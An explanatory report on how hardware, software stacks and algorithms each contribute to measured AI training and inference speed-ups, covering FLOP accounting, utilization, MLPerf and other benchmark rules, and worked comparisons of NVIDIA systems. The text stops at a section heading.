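# Hardware, software stack and algorithms: what drives measured gains in AI system performance

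## What a measured speed-up is made of

AI systems do two kinds of computing. In training, a developer feeds a model large amounts of data and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that fix its behavior, until it predicts well. In inference, the finished model answers requests. Both get faster and cheaper year after year, for several reasons. Chip makers build chips that do more arithmetic per second. Engineers improve the software and networks around the chips so that less of this capacity is wasted. Researchers find new algorithms, meaning model designs and training methods, that reach the same result with less arithmetic. Developers also buy more chips, which shortens a training run without making any part of it more efficient.

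A measured speed-up combines the effects of hardware, software and algorithms. If a model trains twice as fast as it did last year, that number alone does not show which of these improved. The cause matters to forecasters who extrapolate from computing power and to legislators who write limits in numbers of operations. Standardized benchmarks such as MLPerf, an industry suite that times whole systems on set tasks, help to separate the causes. Reading their results takes a few terms and one equation.

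### Counting work and measuring speed

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication or addition, on numbers with a fractional part. A FLOP count measures the amount of work done, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is the rate at which it is done. Many papers write "FLOPs" for the count and "FLOPS" for the rate, so readers often have to infer which is meant from context. Chip makers state rates in TFLOP/s (10¹² per second) or PFLOP/s (10¹⁵ per second).

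Even the operation count depends on a convention. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which pairs nearly every multiplication with an addition, and chips run each pair as one instruction. *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, counts the pair as two FLOP, as chip data sheets do. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some profilers (tools that count the operations in a program) count it as one, which halves their totals.

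For most language models, training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP, where tokens are the words or pieces of words that the model reads. Predicting from one token takes about two FLOP per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) applies the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens and gets about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and Epoch AI counts only those.

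### Peak performance and number formats

A chip's peak performance is the highest FLOP/s it can reach according to its data sheet. The figure is only meaningful for a given number format, or precision, which is how many bits the chip uses to store each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, BF16 uses 16, FP8 uses 8, and NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses 4. More bits keep a number more exact but take more storage and computing, and developers have moved toward fewer bits over time, according to Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware*. A Rubin chip, NVIDIA's newest generation, has a peak of 33 TFLOP/s with 64-bit numbers and 35 PFLOP/s with 4-bit ones, about a thousand times as much.

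The question "how much faster is the new chip?" therefore has several correct answers. The table compares Rubin with its predecessor, Blackwell, for which the research firm SemiAnalysis lists per-chip figures.

| Per chip | Blackwell | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, BF16 | 2.5 PFLOP/s | 4 PFLOP/s | 1.6 |
| Peak, FP8 | 5 PFLOP/s | 17.5 PFLOP/s | 3.5 |
| Peak, 4-bit | 10 PFLOP/s | 35 PFLOP/s | 3.5 |
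| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 2.4 |

All the peaks in the table are "dense" figures, which assume that the chip carries out every operation. NVIDIA also advertises 50 PFLOP/s for Rubin in 4-bit inference, but that is a "sparse" figure, which depends on the chip skipping multiplications by zero. Comparing one chip's sparse figure with another's dense figure gives an apparent improvement that workloads may not achieve.

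Using fewer bits also means more rounding, which can make the model less accurate. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HPC AI500*, trained an image classifier with a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. The FLOP/s doubled, but accuracy fell by 0.12% on one machine and by about 1% on eight. Methods have improved since then. A 4-bit number can take only sixteen values, so NVFP4 attaches a scaling factor to every block of sixteen numbers. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that a 12-billion-parameter model trained this way on 10 trillion tokens closely matched the accuracy of an FP8 version. It is less clear whether the same holds for the largest production runs. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares 4-bit training recipes on medium-sized models and leaves that question open.

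### Utilization

Real programs never run at a chip's peak performance. Utilization is the FLOP/s that a chip achieves on a real task divided by that peak. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) gives the usual formula for language models as tokens per second times FLOP per token, divided by the peak for the number format in use. If an engineer trains in FP8 on a Blackwell chip but divides by the BF16 peak, the calculated utilization is twice the true value.

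Monitoring tools display a similarly named but different quantity, "GPU utilization", which causes much confusion. It measures only the share of time in which the GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work, is running something. Enskat and Wiesner trained small language models on six types of chip. When a chip handled one training example at a time, it achieved around 1% of its peak FLOP/s, while the monitoring tools on the NVIDIA chips showed 40–55%. On a chip from AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor, the tool showed 100% in every run.

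Training a large language model across many chips typically reaches 30–50% of peak, by Epoch AI's estimate. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1. Some workloads reach far less, such as a recommendation model that *EvoSkillRec* (2026) measured at 1.43%. Models of this type do little matrix arithmetic relative to the tables they have to look up. A test in *Democratizing AI* (2025) ran a single large matrix multiplication repeatedly, without a model, and reached 90% of the data-sheet peak on one supercomputer's chips and 65% on another's. So part of the gap exists even when no model or network is involved.

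### Where the time goes

The software stack is everything between the model and the chip. Together with the hardware, it forms a series of layers, each of which can waste or save time.

Developers write the model in a framework, such as PyTorch, at the top of the software stack. If the framework is slow to hand over data or instructions, the chips sit idle. Below it, the compiler turns the model's description into small programs called kernels and decides their order and grouping. It can reduce memory accesses by fusing neighboring operations into one, which *Characterizing Deep Learning Training Workloads on Alibaba-PAI* (2019) suggested as a way to speed up a speech model. Each kernel runs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and a badly written kernel leaves much of the chip idle.

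A communication library handles the exchange of results among chips, and it takes longer when it sends many small messages instead of a few large ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an example from the training of Beam, a mixture-of-experts model from the company Reflection. On about 6,000 chips, sending each statistic used to monitor training separately took around 15 seconds per step, and packing them together cut this to about one second. The messages travel over the interconnect, the links between chips within a rack and between racks, and a chip that needs another chip's result has to wait for the link. This wait slows mixture-of-experts models most because they spread their parts over many chips.

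Memory holds the parameters and feeds them to the arithmetic units, which are often idle while they wait for data. This normally happens when a large model writes text, since the chip must read a great many parameters to produce each token. Beam's developers put the idle units to use by having a small helper model guess several tokens ahead and the large model check the guesses in one pass. This produced text 1.9 to 3 times as fast on the same chips. At the lowest level, the arithmetic units multiply and add in fixed-size blocks, so a matrix whose dimensions do not fit the blocks leaves some of them empty.

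### The accounting identity

One equation ties these quantities together:

training time = W / (N × P × u)

W is the number of FLOP needed to train a model to a fixed quality, N the number of chips, P the peak performance of each chip and u the utilization. Better chips raise P, a better software stack raises u, better algorithms lower W, and spending raises N. *DES-LOC* (2025), a paper on training with little communication between chips, uses the equation in this form to predict training time. Leaving out u assumes that chips always run at their peak. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a study of what university laboratories can afford to train, makes this assumption for a first estimate but calls it unrealistic.

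The definition of W specifies a fixed model quality, because a developer could otherwise cut the work by accepting a worse model. Algorithmic efficiency measures how few FLOP a method needs to reach a given quality, so halving W doubles algorithmic efficiency. Some training programs save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again later. By convention, W usually excludes these repeated operations, and the time they take appears as lower utilization.

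The equation is true by definition, because u is whatever is left after W, N and P have been accounted for. Anything that slows a run down, such as a poor kernel, a congested network or a memory bottleneck, therefore lowers u. The equation makes predictions only when someone guesses u in advance, and the guess can be wrong. The Alibaba paper assumed 70% for an image classifier and predicted 0.149 seconds for a given batch of arithmetic. The measured time was 0.126 seconds, which puts u near 83%.

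Researchers also rearrange the equation to estimate how much work went into a model when the developer discloses only the hardware and the time. OpenAI reported about 2,500 chip-days for its ImageGPT model, on chips with a peak of 125 TFLOP/s. Epoch AI assumes a utilization of 0.3 and estimates 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. A utilization of 0.5 would make the estimate two-thirds higher.

### Why the factors multiply

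Suppose a developer trains a model to the same quality a year later. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new time, which by the identity equals the product of four ratios: the fall in W and the rises in N, P and u. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so if each factor's contribution is the logarithm of its ratio, the contributions add up to the logarithm of the speed-up.

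Epoch AI applied this method to the growth in computing per training run across 63 leading models released since 2018. Each year the number of chips rose by a factor of 1.69, training time by 1.53 and peak performance per chip by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, about 40% of the growth came from using more chips, a third from longer runs and a little over a quarter from faster chips. Utilization seems to have risen by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but only 22 of the models had usable figures, and Epoch AI left it out of the main result. These shares don't cover improvements in algorithms, which change the quality achieved per FLOP.

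Suppose a developer needs W = 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model and has N = 1,000 chips, each with a peak of P = 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and running at a fraction u = 0.4 of that peak. Together the chips deliver 1,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so training takes 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

The developer then replaces the chips with the same number of new ones that have twice the peak. The software is not yet ready for them, and memory has not kept pace with the arithmetic, so utilization drops to 0.3. Meanwhile a better training method cuts W by a fifth, to 8 × 10²³. Training now takes about 533,000 seconds, or 6.2 days. The ratios are 2 for the chip, 0.75 for utilization and 1.25 for the algorithm (1 divided by 0.8), and

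2 × 0.75 × 1.25 = 1.875

The chip's speed doubled, utilization fell by 25% and a better algorithm added 25%, so the run is 1.875 times as fast (2 × 0.75 × 1.25). These factors multiply, so adding the percentages would overstate the gain as a doubling. Their natural logarithms can be added. The chip contributes 0.69, utilization −0.29 and the algorithm 0.22, which sum to 0.63, the logarithm of 1.875. The chip therefore accounts for 110% of the gain, the algorithm for 36% and utilization for −46%. The chip's share exceeds 100% because lower utilization slowed the run.

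Three observers could report three different speed-ups for this upgrade. The data sheet supports a factor of 2. A benchmark that keeps the model and the number of chips the same would measure 1.5, because it leaves out the new training method. The developer's elapsed time improves by a factor of 1.875.

Smaller number formats affect more than one factor, because they raise P but can also change u, and their rounding can change the number of tokens a model needs and therefore W. Memory and interconnect are hardware bought along with the chip, but they enter the equation only through u, which combines their effect with that of the software.

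## What system benchmarks hold fixed and what they let vary

A system benchmark times a whole system on a full task, under rules that keep some of the quantities W, N, P and u constant. The constant quantities cannot explain a difference between two results. The most widely used rules are those of MLPerf, which began in 2018 and is now run by the industry consortium MLCommons.

### How MLPerf Training works

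MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a given model on a given data set to a set quality. For language models, the quality measure is usually the loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting the next token. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) explains why the benchmark does not simply measure throughput, the amount of data processed per second. Smaller number formats raise throughput, but the resulting drop in accuracy may appear only after many passes over the data. Throughput also rises with batch size, the number of examples processed before each parameter update, but a model trained on very large batches tends to learn less from each example. The time to a fixed quality includes both effects.

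MLPerf timing starts when the system first touches the training or validation data and stops when the model reaches the target on the validation data, which developers keep out of training. Mattson and colleagues excluded machine start-up time and up to 20 minutes for building and compiling the model because MLPerf's data sets are much smaller than industrial ones. Start-up time that barely matters in a run of several weeks would dominate a run of several minutes. MLPerf times are therefore a poor guide to how long a user waits for a short job.

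Two runs of the same program on the same machine take different times, because training usually starts from random parameters and reads the data in random order. In the first rounds, submitters ran each image benchmark five times and every other benchmark ten times, and MLPerf dropped the fastest and slowest runs and averaged the rest. The number of runs now depends on the benchmark. For the v3.0 round, the server maker Dell lists 40 runs for a medical imaging model and three for a large language model. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* page, the variation that remains after averaging is very roughly ±2.5% for image benchmarks and ±5% for the others, so a lead of 3 or 4% on a language model is weak evidence that one system is faster than another.

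Each submitter to MLPerf hands in its code, its training logs and a description of its system. A committee made up mostly of the submitters' own representatives reviews the entries before MLPerf publishes this material with the results. MLPerf's submission rules give submitters a week to file objections to one another's entries, a second week to settle them and a third for corrections. The committee looks for a "grudging consensus" and votes if it can't reach one, with one vote per company. Members may vote on their own company's entries, since their competitors vote too.

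Under this system, the people best able to spot a trick have a commercial reason to look for one. But the committee's discussions are confidential, and it may waive a fault that changes performance by less than 2%. Most of its members work for companies that sell or rent AI systems, and customers have no vote.

Entries also have to pass an automatic check, because a run could reach the target in suspiciously few passes over the data through luck or an undeclared change in the training method. Dell describes a program that compares each entry with runs of MLPerf's reference version, which set a lower limit on the number of passes. MLCommons has also increased the times of runs that finished in fewer passes than the reference, to reflect the expected number of passes.

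### Closed and open divisions

Submitters enter results in one of two divisions. In the closed division, they must train the same model as the reference program, with the same data, the same method for adjusting parameters and mathematically equivalent operations. They may rewrite the software, choose among the permitted number formats and use any number of chips. The requirements keep W nearly constant, so differences in time come mainly from N, P and u. Without them, a company could beat a competitor by training an easier model, and the comparison wouldn't show whose machine was faster.

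W can still change somewhat, because the best batch size depends on the number of chips. The rules therefore let submitters adjust a few hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training. For GPT-OSS 20B, a small mixture-of-experts model, MLCommons (2026) allows changes to three: the batch size, the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) and the warm-up (how gradually the learning rate rises initially). A company with more computers could search longer for good values, so MLPerf limits this advantage by letting submitters copy a competitor's hyperparameters during the review and resubmit, provided they change nothing else.

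In the v6.0 round of June 2026, submitters used several 4-bit recipes. All of them had to meet the same accuracy threshold (MLCommons, 2026), so a recipe whose rounding slows learning takes longer to reach it.

The open division keeps the data set and the quality measure but lets submitters change the model and the training method. A v6.0 result from the server maker HPE shows how much this can change W. According to HPE's statement in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026), it trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, on a single rack of NVIDIA chips. The starting time was 475 minutes. Shortening the warm-up to 150 steps cut this to 158 minutes, and reducing the batch size as well cut it to 50. The rack stayed the same, so nearly all of the 9.5-fold gain came from settings that suited a small machine. Anyone who compared the 50 minutes with another company's closed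 result would wrongly attribute the effect of the training settings to the rack.

### How MLPerf Inference works

Inference has no target to train toward, so *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) fixes the trained model and sets a minimum accuracy for its answers. In the first version, most models had to keep 99% of the accuracy they reached with 32-bit numbers. Submitters could use fewer bits if they met this target. The open division also allows other models and retraining.

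The measured speed depends heavily on how requests arrive and how quickly the system must answer them. MLPerf therefore tests several scenarios:

- In the offline scenario, the system has all the requests from the start and only throughput counts. It can process them in large batches, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy.
- In the server scenario, requests arrive at random moments, as they do on a website. The score is the highest rate of requests at which the system still meets a limit on response time.
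- The interactive scenario, which MLCommons introduced in 2025, works like the server scenario but has tighter limits. It represents uses such as AI agents, which call a model many times in a row.

The limits for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, are much tighter in the interactive scenario than in the server scenario. The server scenario requires the first token within 2 seconds and later tokens at intervals of at most 80 milliseconds, or about 12 tokens per second for each user. For the interactive scenario, MLCommons (2026) sets the limits at 1.5 seconds and 15 milliseconds, or about 67 tokens per second. Both limits apply at the 99th percentile, so only about one request in a hundred may miss them. A system that must answer this fast cannot wait to collect a large batch, so each chip produces fewer tokens in total. One chip running one model can therefore have a different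 throughput in each of the three scenarios, and only results from the same scenario are comparable.

For the interactive test of DeepSeek-R1, MLCommons allows the guess-and-check method that Reflection used for Beam. Every submitter must use the same helper model, which DeepSeek released with DeepSeek-R1, because otherwise a company with a better helper would appear to have a faster chip.

### Benchmarks with other rules

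MLPerf's closed division fixes the algorithm to compare machines, whereas AlgoPerf, another MLCommons benchmark, fixes the machine to compare training algorithms. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider et al., 2023) describes AlgoPerf. Every entry runs on the same type of machine, with eight NVIDIA V100 chips, and trains the same set of models to the same targets. Entrants supply the training algorithm, which includes the rule for adjusting parameters, the batch size and the way of choosing examples. The score depends on elapsed time, so an algorithm that needs half as many steps gains nothing if each step takes twice as long.

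The nanoGPT speedrun, an informal contest that Keller Jordan started in 2024, also fixes the machine. Entrants train a small language model on eight NVIDIA H100 chips until its loss on a fixed set of text falls to 3.28. They may change the model's design, the training method and the low-level code. A record can therefore come from a better algorithm or faster kernels, and the time alone does not show which. Entrants publish their code, so others can rerun a record with one change removed and see how much slower it gets.

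SemiAnalysis launched the inference benchmark InferenceMAX in October 2025 and later renamed it InferenceX. It repeatedly tests publicly available serving software, the programs that run a finished model and answer requests, while MLPerf aims for two inference rounds a year. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX API reference*, anyone can select results by model, hardware, framework and request length. Comparing results across dates with all four held fixed tracks changes in the software.

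MLPerf Endpoints tests a deployed service from the outside, using a small program that sends it requests. MLCommons (2026) describes the system under test as "simply a URL", which can point to a commercial cloud service or a company's own machines. MLCommons released a demonstration version in March 2026 and published results for version 1.0 in November. The tests use realistic jobs, such as coding by AI agents, and check that the agents still complete them correctly. The measurement covers everything behind the URL, including the chips, the network, the number format and how the operator groups requests.

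A result from November shows how much the choice of unit matters. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) compares two NVIDIA systems running Kimi K3, a large open model. The newer system, with 32 Rubin chips, has a provisional result of 41,414 tokens per second at 101 kilowatts. The older one, with 48 chips of the previous generation, produces 2,210 tokens per second at 60 kilowatts. Both give each user at least 50 tokens per second. The newer system delivers about 11 times as many tokens per unit of power and about 28 times as many per chip. Neither ratio separates the chip's contribution from the software's, and the newer system was also serving 1,024 requests at once while the older one served 48.

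| Benchmark | Held fixed | Free to vary | What it can isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf Training, closed | Model, data, target quality, most training settings | Chip, number of chips, number format, software | Software, hardware or scale, if the reader keeps the other two the same |
| MLPerf Training, open | Data, quality measure | Also the model and training method | Training method, if the machine stays the same |
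| MLPerf Inference, closed | Trained model, accuracy, response limits | Chip, number of chips, number format, software | Software or hardware, within one scenario |
| AlgoPerf | Machine, models, data, target quality | Training algorithm | Algorithm |
| nanoGPT speedrun | Machine, data, target loss | Model design, training method, software | Algorithm and software together |
| InferenceX | Model, chip and request length, as the reader selects | Version of public serving software | Software over time |
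| MLPerf Endpoints | Model, tasks, accuracy check | Everything behind the address | The whole service, with no single factor separated |

### Three comparisons, worked on DeepSeek-V3

In MLPerf Training results, comparing the same chip across two rounds mostly measures software, comparing two chips in the same round mostly measures hardware, and comparing different numbers of the same chip measures how well a system scales. Results for DeepSeek-V3, which MLPerf added in v6.0, allow all three comparisons.

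DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. The benchmark covers only a small part of its training, so a time of a few minutes is not the time it takes to train the model from scratch. Submitters start from a version of the finished model and train it on a new text collection until the loss reaches 3.6. MLCommons (2026) chose this starting point because a mixture-of-experts model at first spreads tokens unevenly among its experts, and in early tests this phase took up about half of the benchmark. With the new starting point, the load is balanced for more than 98% of the run.

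The table lists times for three NVIDIA systems. GB200 uses the original Blackwell chip, GB300 uses a later version called Blackwell Ultra, and Vera Rubin uses the newer Rubin chip.

| Round | System | Chips | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| v6.0, June 2026 | GB200 | 4,096 | 4.38 |
| v6.0 | GB200 | 8,192 | 3.34 |
| v6.0 | GB300 | 2,048 | 5.54 |
| v6.0 | GB300 | 4,096 | 3.09 |
| v6.0 | GB300 | 8,192 | 2.02 |
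| v6.1, November 2026 | GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 |
| v6.1 | Vera Rubin | 256 | 16 |
| v6.1 | Vera Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 |

In the v6.1 round, 1,024 GB300 chips took 8.03 minutes and 1,024 Vera Rubin chips took 4.14, making the newer system 1.94 times as fast (NVIDIA, 2026). The model, target and number of chips were the same, so most of the difference comes from the hardware, including the faster memory and links that come with the new chips. Software also affects the result. Engineers had already spent months tuning the GB300 systems, whereas Vera Rubin was making its debut, so the ratio may grow as its software matures.

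If each time could be off by 5% in either direction, the true ratio would lie between about 1.8 and 2.1. The DeepSeek-V3 times probably vary less, since MLCommons gives a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 1.5%. The ratio also depends on the model. It was 1.4 to 1.6 on the other six benchmarks in the round.

Even on one model, the speed ratio between two chips can change with the size of the system. GB300 was 1.42 times as fast as GB200 with 4,096 chips and 1.65 times as fast with 8,192, based on the v6.0 times for GB200 listed by Wccftech, a technology news site. Submitters tune their own software, so some of this change may be due to who ran the machines.

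Comparing the same chip across two rounds gives the same-chip gain, which people usually credit to the software stack. The comparison works best when the number of chips is also the same. For GB300, the smallest v6.0 run by the cloud company CoreWeave used 2,048 chips, while NVIDIA's v6.1 comparison used 1,024, so the gain has to be estimated. CoreWeave's run took 5.54 minutes in June. If doubling the chips at best halves the time, 1,024 chips would have taken at most 11.1 minutes.

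Doubling the number of chips rarely doubles the speed. When CoreWeave went from 2,048 to 4,096 chips, its speed rose by a factor of 1.79. If the same factor applied between 1,024 and 2,048 chips, the June time for 1,024 chips would have been about 9.9 minutes. The November time was 8.03 minutes, so speed rose over the five months by a factor of 1.24 under this assumption, or 1.38 if doubling the chips had doubled the speed. The two results may come from different companies, in which case part of the gain may only reflect better tuning by one of them.

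When CoreWeave scaled from 2,048 to 4,096 to 8,192 GB300 chips, its times fell from 5.54 to 3.09 to 2.02 minutes. The first doubling delivered 90% of the ideal speedup and the second 76%, so four times as many chips gave 2.7 times the speed. CoreWeave's statement for MLCommons calls this scaling "near-linear". Koparkar reports about 97% of the ideal speedup for Vera Rubin from 256 to 1,024 chips, but it is easier to scale well at those sizes.

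Comparing the two rounds gives a wider range. The 8,192 GB300 chips in v6.0 were about four times as fast as the 1,024 in v6.1, with eight times as many chips. The larger system therefore used about twice as many chip-minutes to reach the target, roughly 16,500 against 8,200. But v6.1 also had five more months of software work behind it, so running both sizes with its November software would probably have given a speedup somewhat above four.

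Scaling suffers for two reasons, which affect different terms of the accounting identity. More chips have to exchange more results, which lowers u, and they call for larger batches, which can raise W. Mattson and colleagues give the example of ResNet-50, an image classifier that needed around 64 passes over the data to reach its target with a batch of about 4,000 images. With a batch of 16,000, it could need more than 80 passes, which raised the computation by about 30%.

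The DeepSeek-V3 benchmark has a minimum batch of 15,360 sequences. MLCommons set this floor to match the batch sizes in DeepSeek's own training and to stop submitters from winning with tiny batches that nobody uses at that scale. The minimum batch gives each chip the equivalent of 15 sequences per step on 1,024 chips, but fewer than two on 8,192. A submitter using that many chips can either accept that each one does little work between exchanges with other chips, or increase the batch and perhaps process more text in total.

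The finishing time alone does not show how much of the loss comes from W and how much from u. MLPerf's published logs record the batch size and the progress toward the target, so a reader can calculate how much text each run processed. Dividing the larger amount by the smaller gives the factor by which W changed, and the rest of the loss comes from u.

Many announced gains combine several changes. In its v6.0 statement, AMD reports a 3.5-fold gain on Llama 2 70B since v5.0. Over that period, it moved from its MI300X chip to the MI355X, from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, and to newer software. The 3.5-fold figure is a fair measure of what a customer gains by making all three changes, but separating their contributions would require further runs.

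### Early MLPerf results

The original MLPerf paper compared the benchmark's first two rounds, v0.5 and v0.6, which were six months apart and ran on the same underlying hardware. The best time on 16 chips improved by a factor of 1.3 on average, even though MLPerf had raised three of the five quality targets compared. The ResNet-50 target, for example, rose from 74.9% to 75.9%. The fastest entries of any size used 5.5 times as many chips on average in v0.6 as in v0.5.

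Mattson and colleagues attribute the factor of 1.3 partly to changes in MLPerf's rules and partly to better implementations, but do not say how much each contributed. One rule change allowed LARS, a method of adjusting parameters that works better with very large batches of images. It reduces the number of passes a large system needs, which lowers W.

Later announcements often compared the fastest entries regardless of size. In June 2023, MLCommons reported that the best results had improved by up to 49 times since the first round in 2018. Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would give a factor of about 5.7 over five years. Samuel K. Moore made a similar comparison in *AI Training Is Outpacing Moore's Law* (IEEE Spectrum, 2021). He wrote that denser transistors would explain a little more than a doubling of performance between the early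 MLPerf results and those of June 2021, while the best results had improved 6.8 to 11 times. He credited the difference to software and to better chip and computer designs.

The 49-fold figure is harder to interpret because it compares the fastest system of 2018 with the fastest of 2023, and companies built much larger systems in between. The 5.7-fold figure for transistor density describes a single chip, so part of the gap between the two figures comes from using more chips.

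## The view that peak chip performance is a good enough measure

Benchmarks such as MLPerf cover only the years since 2018 and the machines that companies chose to enter. Many forecasters therefore use data-sheet figures for each new chip's peak FLOP/s and FLOP/s per dollar. They accept that real programs run well below peak. But if programs reach about the same fraction of peak each year, growth in peak performance is a fair guide to growth in delivered performance.

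Data sheets exist for nearly every AI chip, and Epoch AI has collected figures for more than 180. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) study 102 NVIDIA chips dating back to 2007. They use peak figures because no benchmark covers chips released over such a long period. Peak figures also let them track arithmetic, memory and price separately, whereas a benchmark time combines them.

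### How fast peak performance has grown

Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted an exponential trend to each quantity by regressing its logarithm on the year. They did this for all 102 chips and again for the best chip of each year. Chips before 2016 had no 16-bit hardware, so their 32-bit peak stands in for the 16-bit peak.

| Growth per year, 2007–2025 | All chips | Best chip of each year |
|---|---|---|
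| Peak, 16-bit | 62% | 69% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 30% |
| Memory capacity | 23% | 30% |
| Launch price | 15% | 23% |

Prices rose more slowly than performance, so 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar grew by about 41% a year. That estimate leaves out roughly a third of the chips because NVIDIA seldom publishes prices for its data-center products.

Epoch AI estimated how much peak performance buyers got per dollar between 2023 and 2025. For each quarter, it added up the peak performance of all chips sold, across 24 types, and divided the total by what buyers paid. Chips that sold in larger numbers therefore count for more. To compare chips across number formats, it multiplied each chip's operations per second by the number of bits per operation, so one 16-bit operation counts as much as four 4-bit ones.

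On this measure, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. A three-year trend that depends so heavily on one product launch is a weak basis for extrapolation. Epoch AI also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes the chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

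An older Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 found that 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, which is growth of about 32% a year. The three estimates of 32%, 41% and 49% cover different periods, chips and number formats. Even for the same format, estimates depend heavily on which chips are included. Del Sozzo and colleagues put growth in 16-bit peak performance at 62% a year, while an Epoch AI analysis of a broader mix of chips put it at 36%.

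### How much room utilization has

Utilization cannot pass 100%, so a run at 40% of peak could become at most 2.5 times as fast through better software alone, as long as the chip, number format and algorithm stay the same. At 62% a year, peak performance grows by that much in under two years, and it can keep growing after that.

The highest speed a chip reaches in practice is below its advertised peak. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data, cites 794.5 TFLOP/s as the most that NVIDIA's H100 reaches when multiplying matrices, which is 80% of the 989 TFLOP/s on its data sheet.

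Published figures for training runs do not rise or fall steadily over time. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* cites 38–43% for Llama 3.1. The table adds one run each from *Deep Ignorance*, the *Beam Model Technical Report* and *Mecellem Models* (2026), which adapted small models to Turkish legal text. All the figures are percentages of the dense BF16 peak.

| Run | Date | Chips | Utilization |
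|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | H100 | 38–43% |
| *Deep Ignorance* | August 2025 | 128 H100 | 56% |
| *Mecellem Models* | January 2026 | Up to 400 H100 | 19–21% |
| Beam | November 2026 | B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 21% in steady running, 18% on average |

The absence of a trend supports using peak figures over long periods, but the share of peak performance achieved varies widely. Going from 20% to 56% of peak equals about two years of growth in peak performance. The *Deep Ignorance* run delivered 558 TFLOP/s per chip, while Beam's run delivered roughly 500 on chips with about two and a half times the peak. The runs are not directly comparable because Beam is a large mixture-of-experts model that ran on thousands of chips. They do show that changes in the model and the size of the system can cancel out a chip generation's gain in peak performance.

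Published utilization figures may also be higher than is typical, because developers tend to report their best-tuned runs. Epoch AI notes that research experiments usually reach lower utilization than final training runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) reviewed several large clusters inside NVIDIA, where training jobs averaged about 20% utilization over two weeks. The company considers 35–50% healthy.

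Self-reported figures can also be wrong. One job in the NVIDIA review reported 54% utilization, seemingly among the best in the fleet, but the chips' counters showed 26%. The training program had miscounted the FLOP of an unusual mixture-of-experts design. Pedersen and colleagues now estimate utilization by multiplying the share of clock cycles in which a chip's matrix units are busy by its clock speed relative to the maximum. Across 608 jobs, this estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with the self-reported figures.

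### Software work that only keeps utilization level

Utilization has not clearly risen, even though engineers constantly improve the software stack. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that faster chips and larger clusters tend to push utilization down, and that much of the engineers' work goes into bringing it back up. An outside observer sees a bigger training run at the same utilization as last year and concludes that computing power grew but the software did not improve.

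Other estimates suggest how far performance can fall below peak. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the overhead of exchanging results at 10–15% for one common training method on 64 chips. Splitting a model into four consecutive stages leaves chips idle for another 15–25% of the time.

Byrnes gives the example of a company that trains at 60% utilization and then buys more chips. The larger cluster has new communication problems, and utilization drops to 40% until engineers fix them and restore it to 60%. If the company doubled its number of chips, the run would be 1.33 times as fast as before without the fixes (2 × 40/60). The fixes add a factor of 1.5, which brings the total speedup to 2. Tracking only peak performance gives the correct total. If the company lists "twice the chips" and "1.5 times from software" as separate gains, readers who multiply them get 3, which counts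 the same improvement twice.

Byrnes also argues that software gains on a fixed machine are limited. He guesses that they could reach 20-fold over a careless first version and perhaps 3-fold over one that engineers have already worked on for months. With the number format unchanged, a 20-fold gain is possible only if the first version ran below 5% of peak. Such gains cannot compound for decades, because utilization cannot exceed 100% and a number format needs at least one bit.

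Byrnes says he is far from expert on the topic and wrote the post quickly. Most of his multipliers are guesses, but the example's arithmetic holds whatever the exact numbers are. The example justifies using peak performance to measure the total speed-up, though not to explain it. If engineers stopped adapting the software, utilization would fall with each new generation of chips. Anyone who extends a peak-performance trend into the future is therefore assuming that this work will continue at the same pace.

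### Testing the view on Vera Rubin

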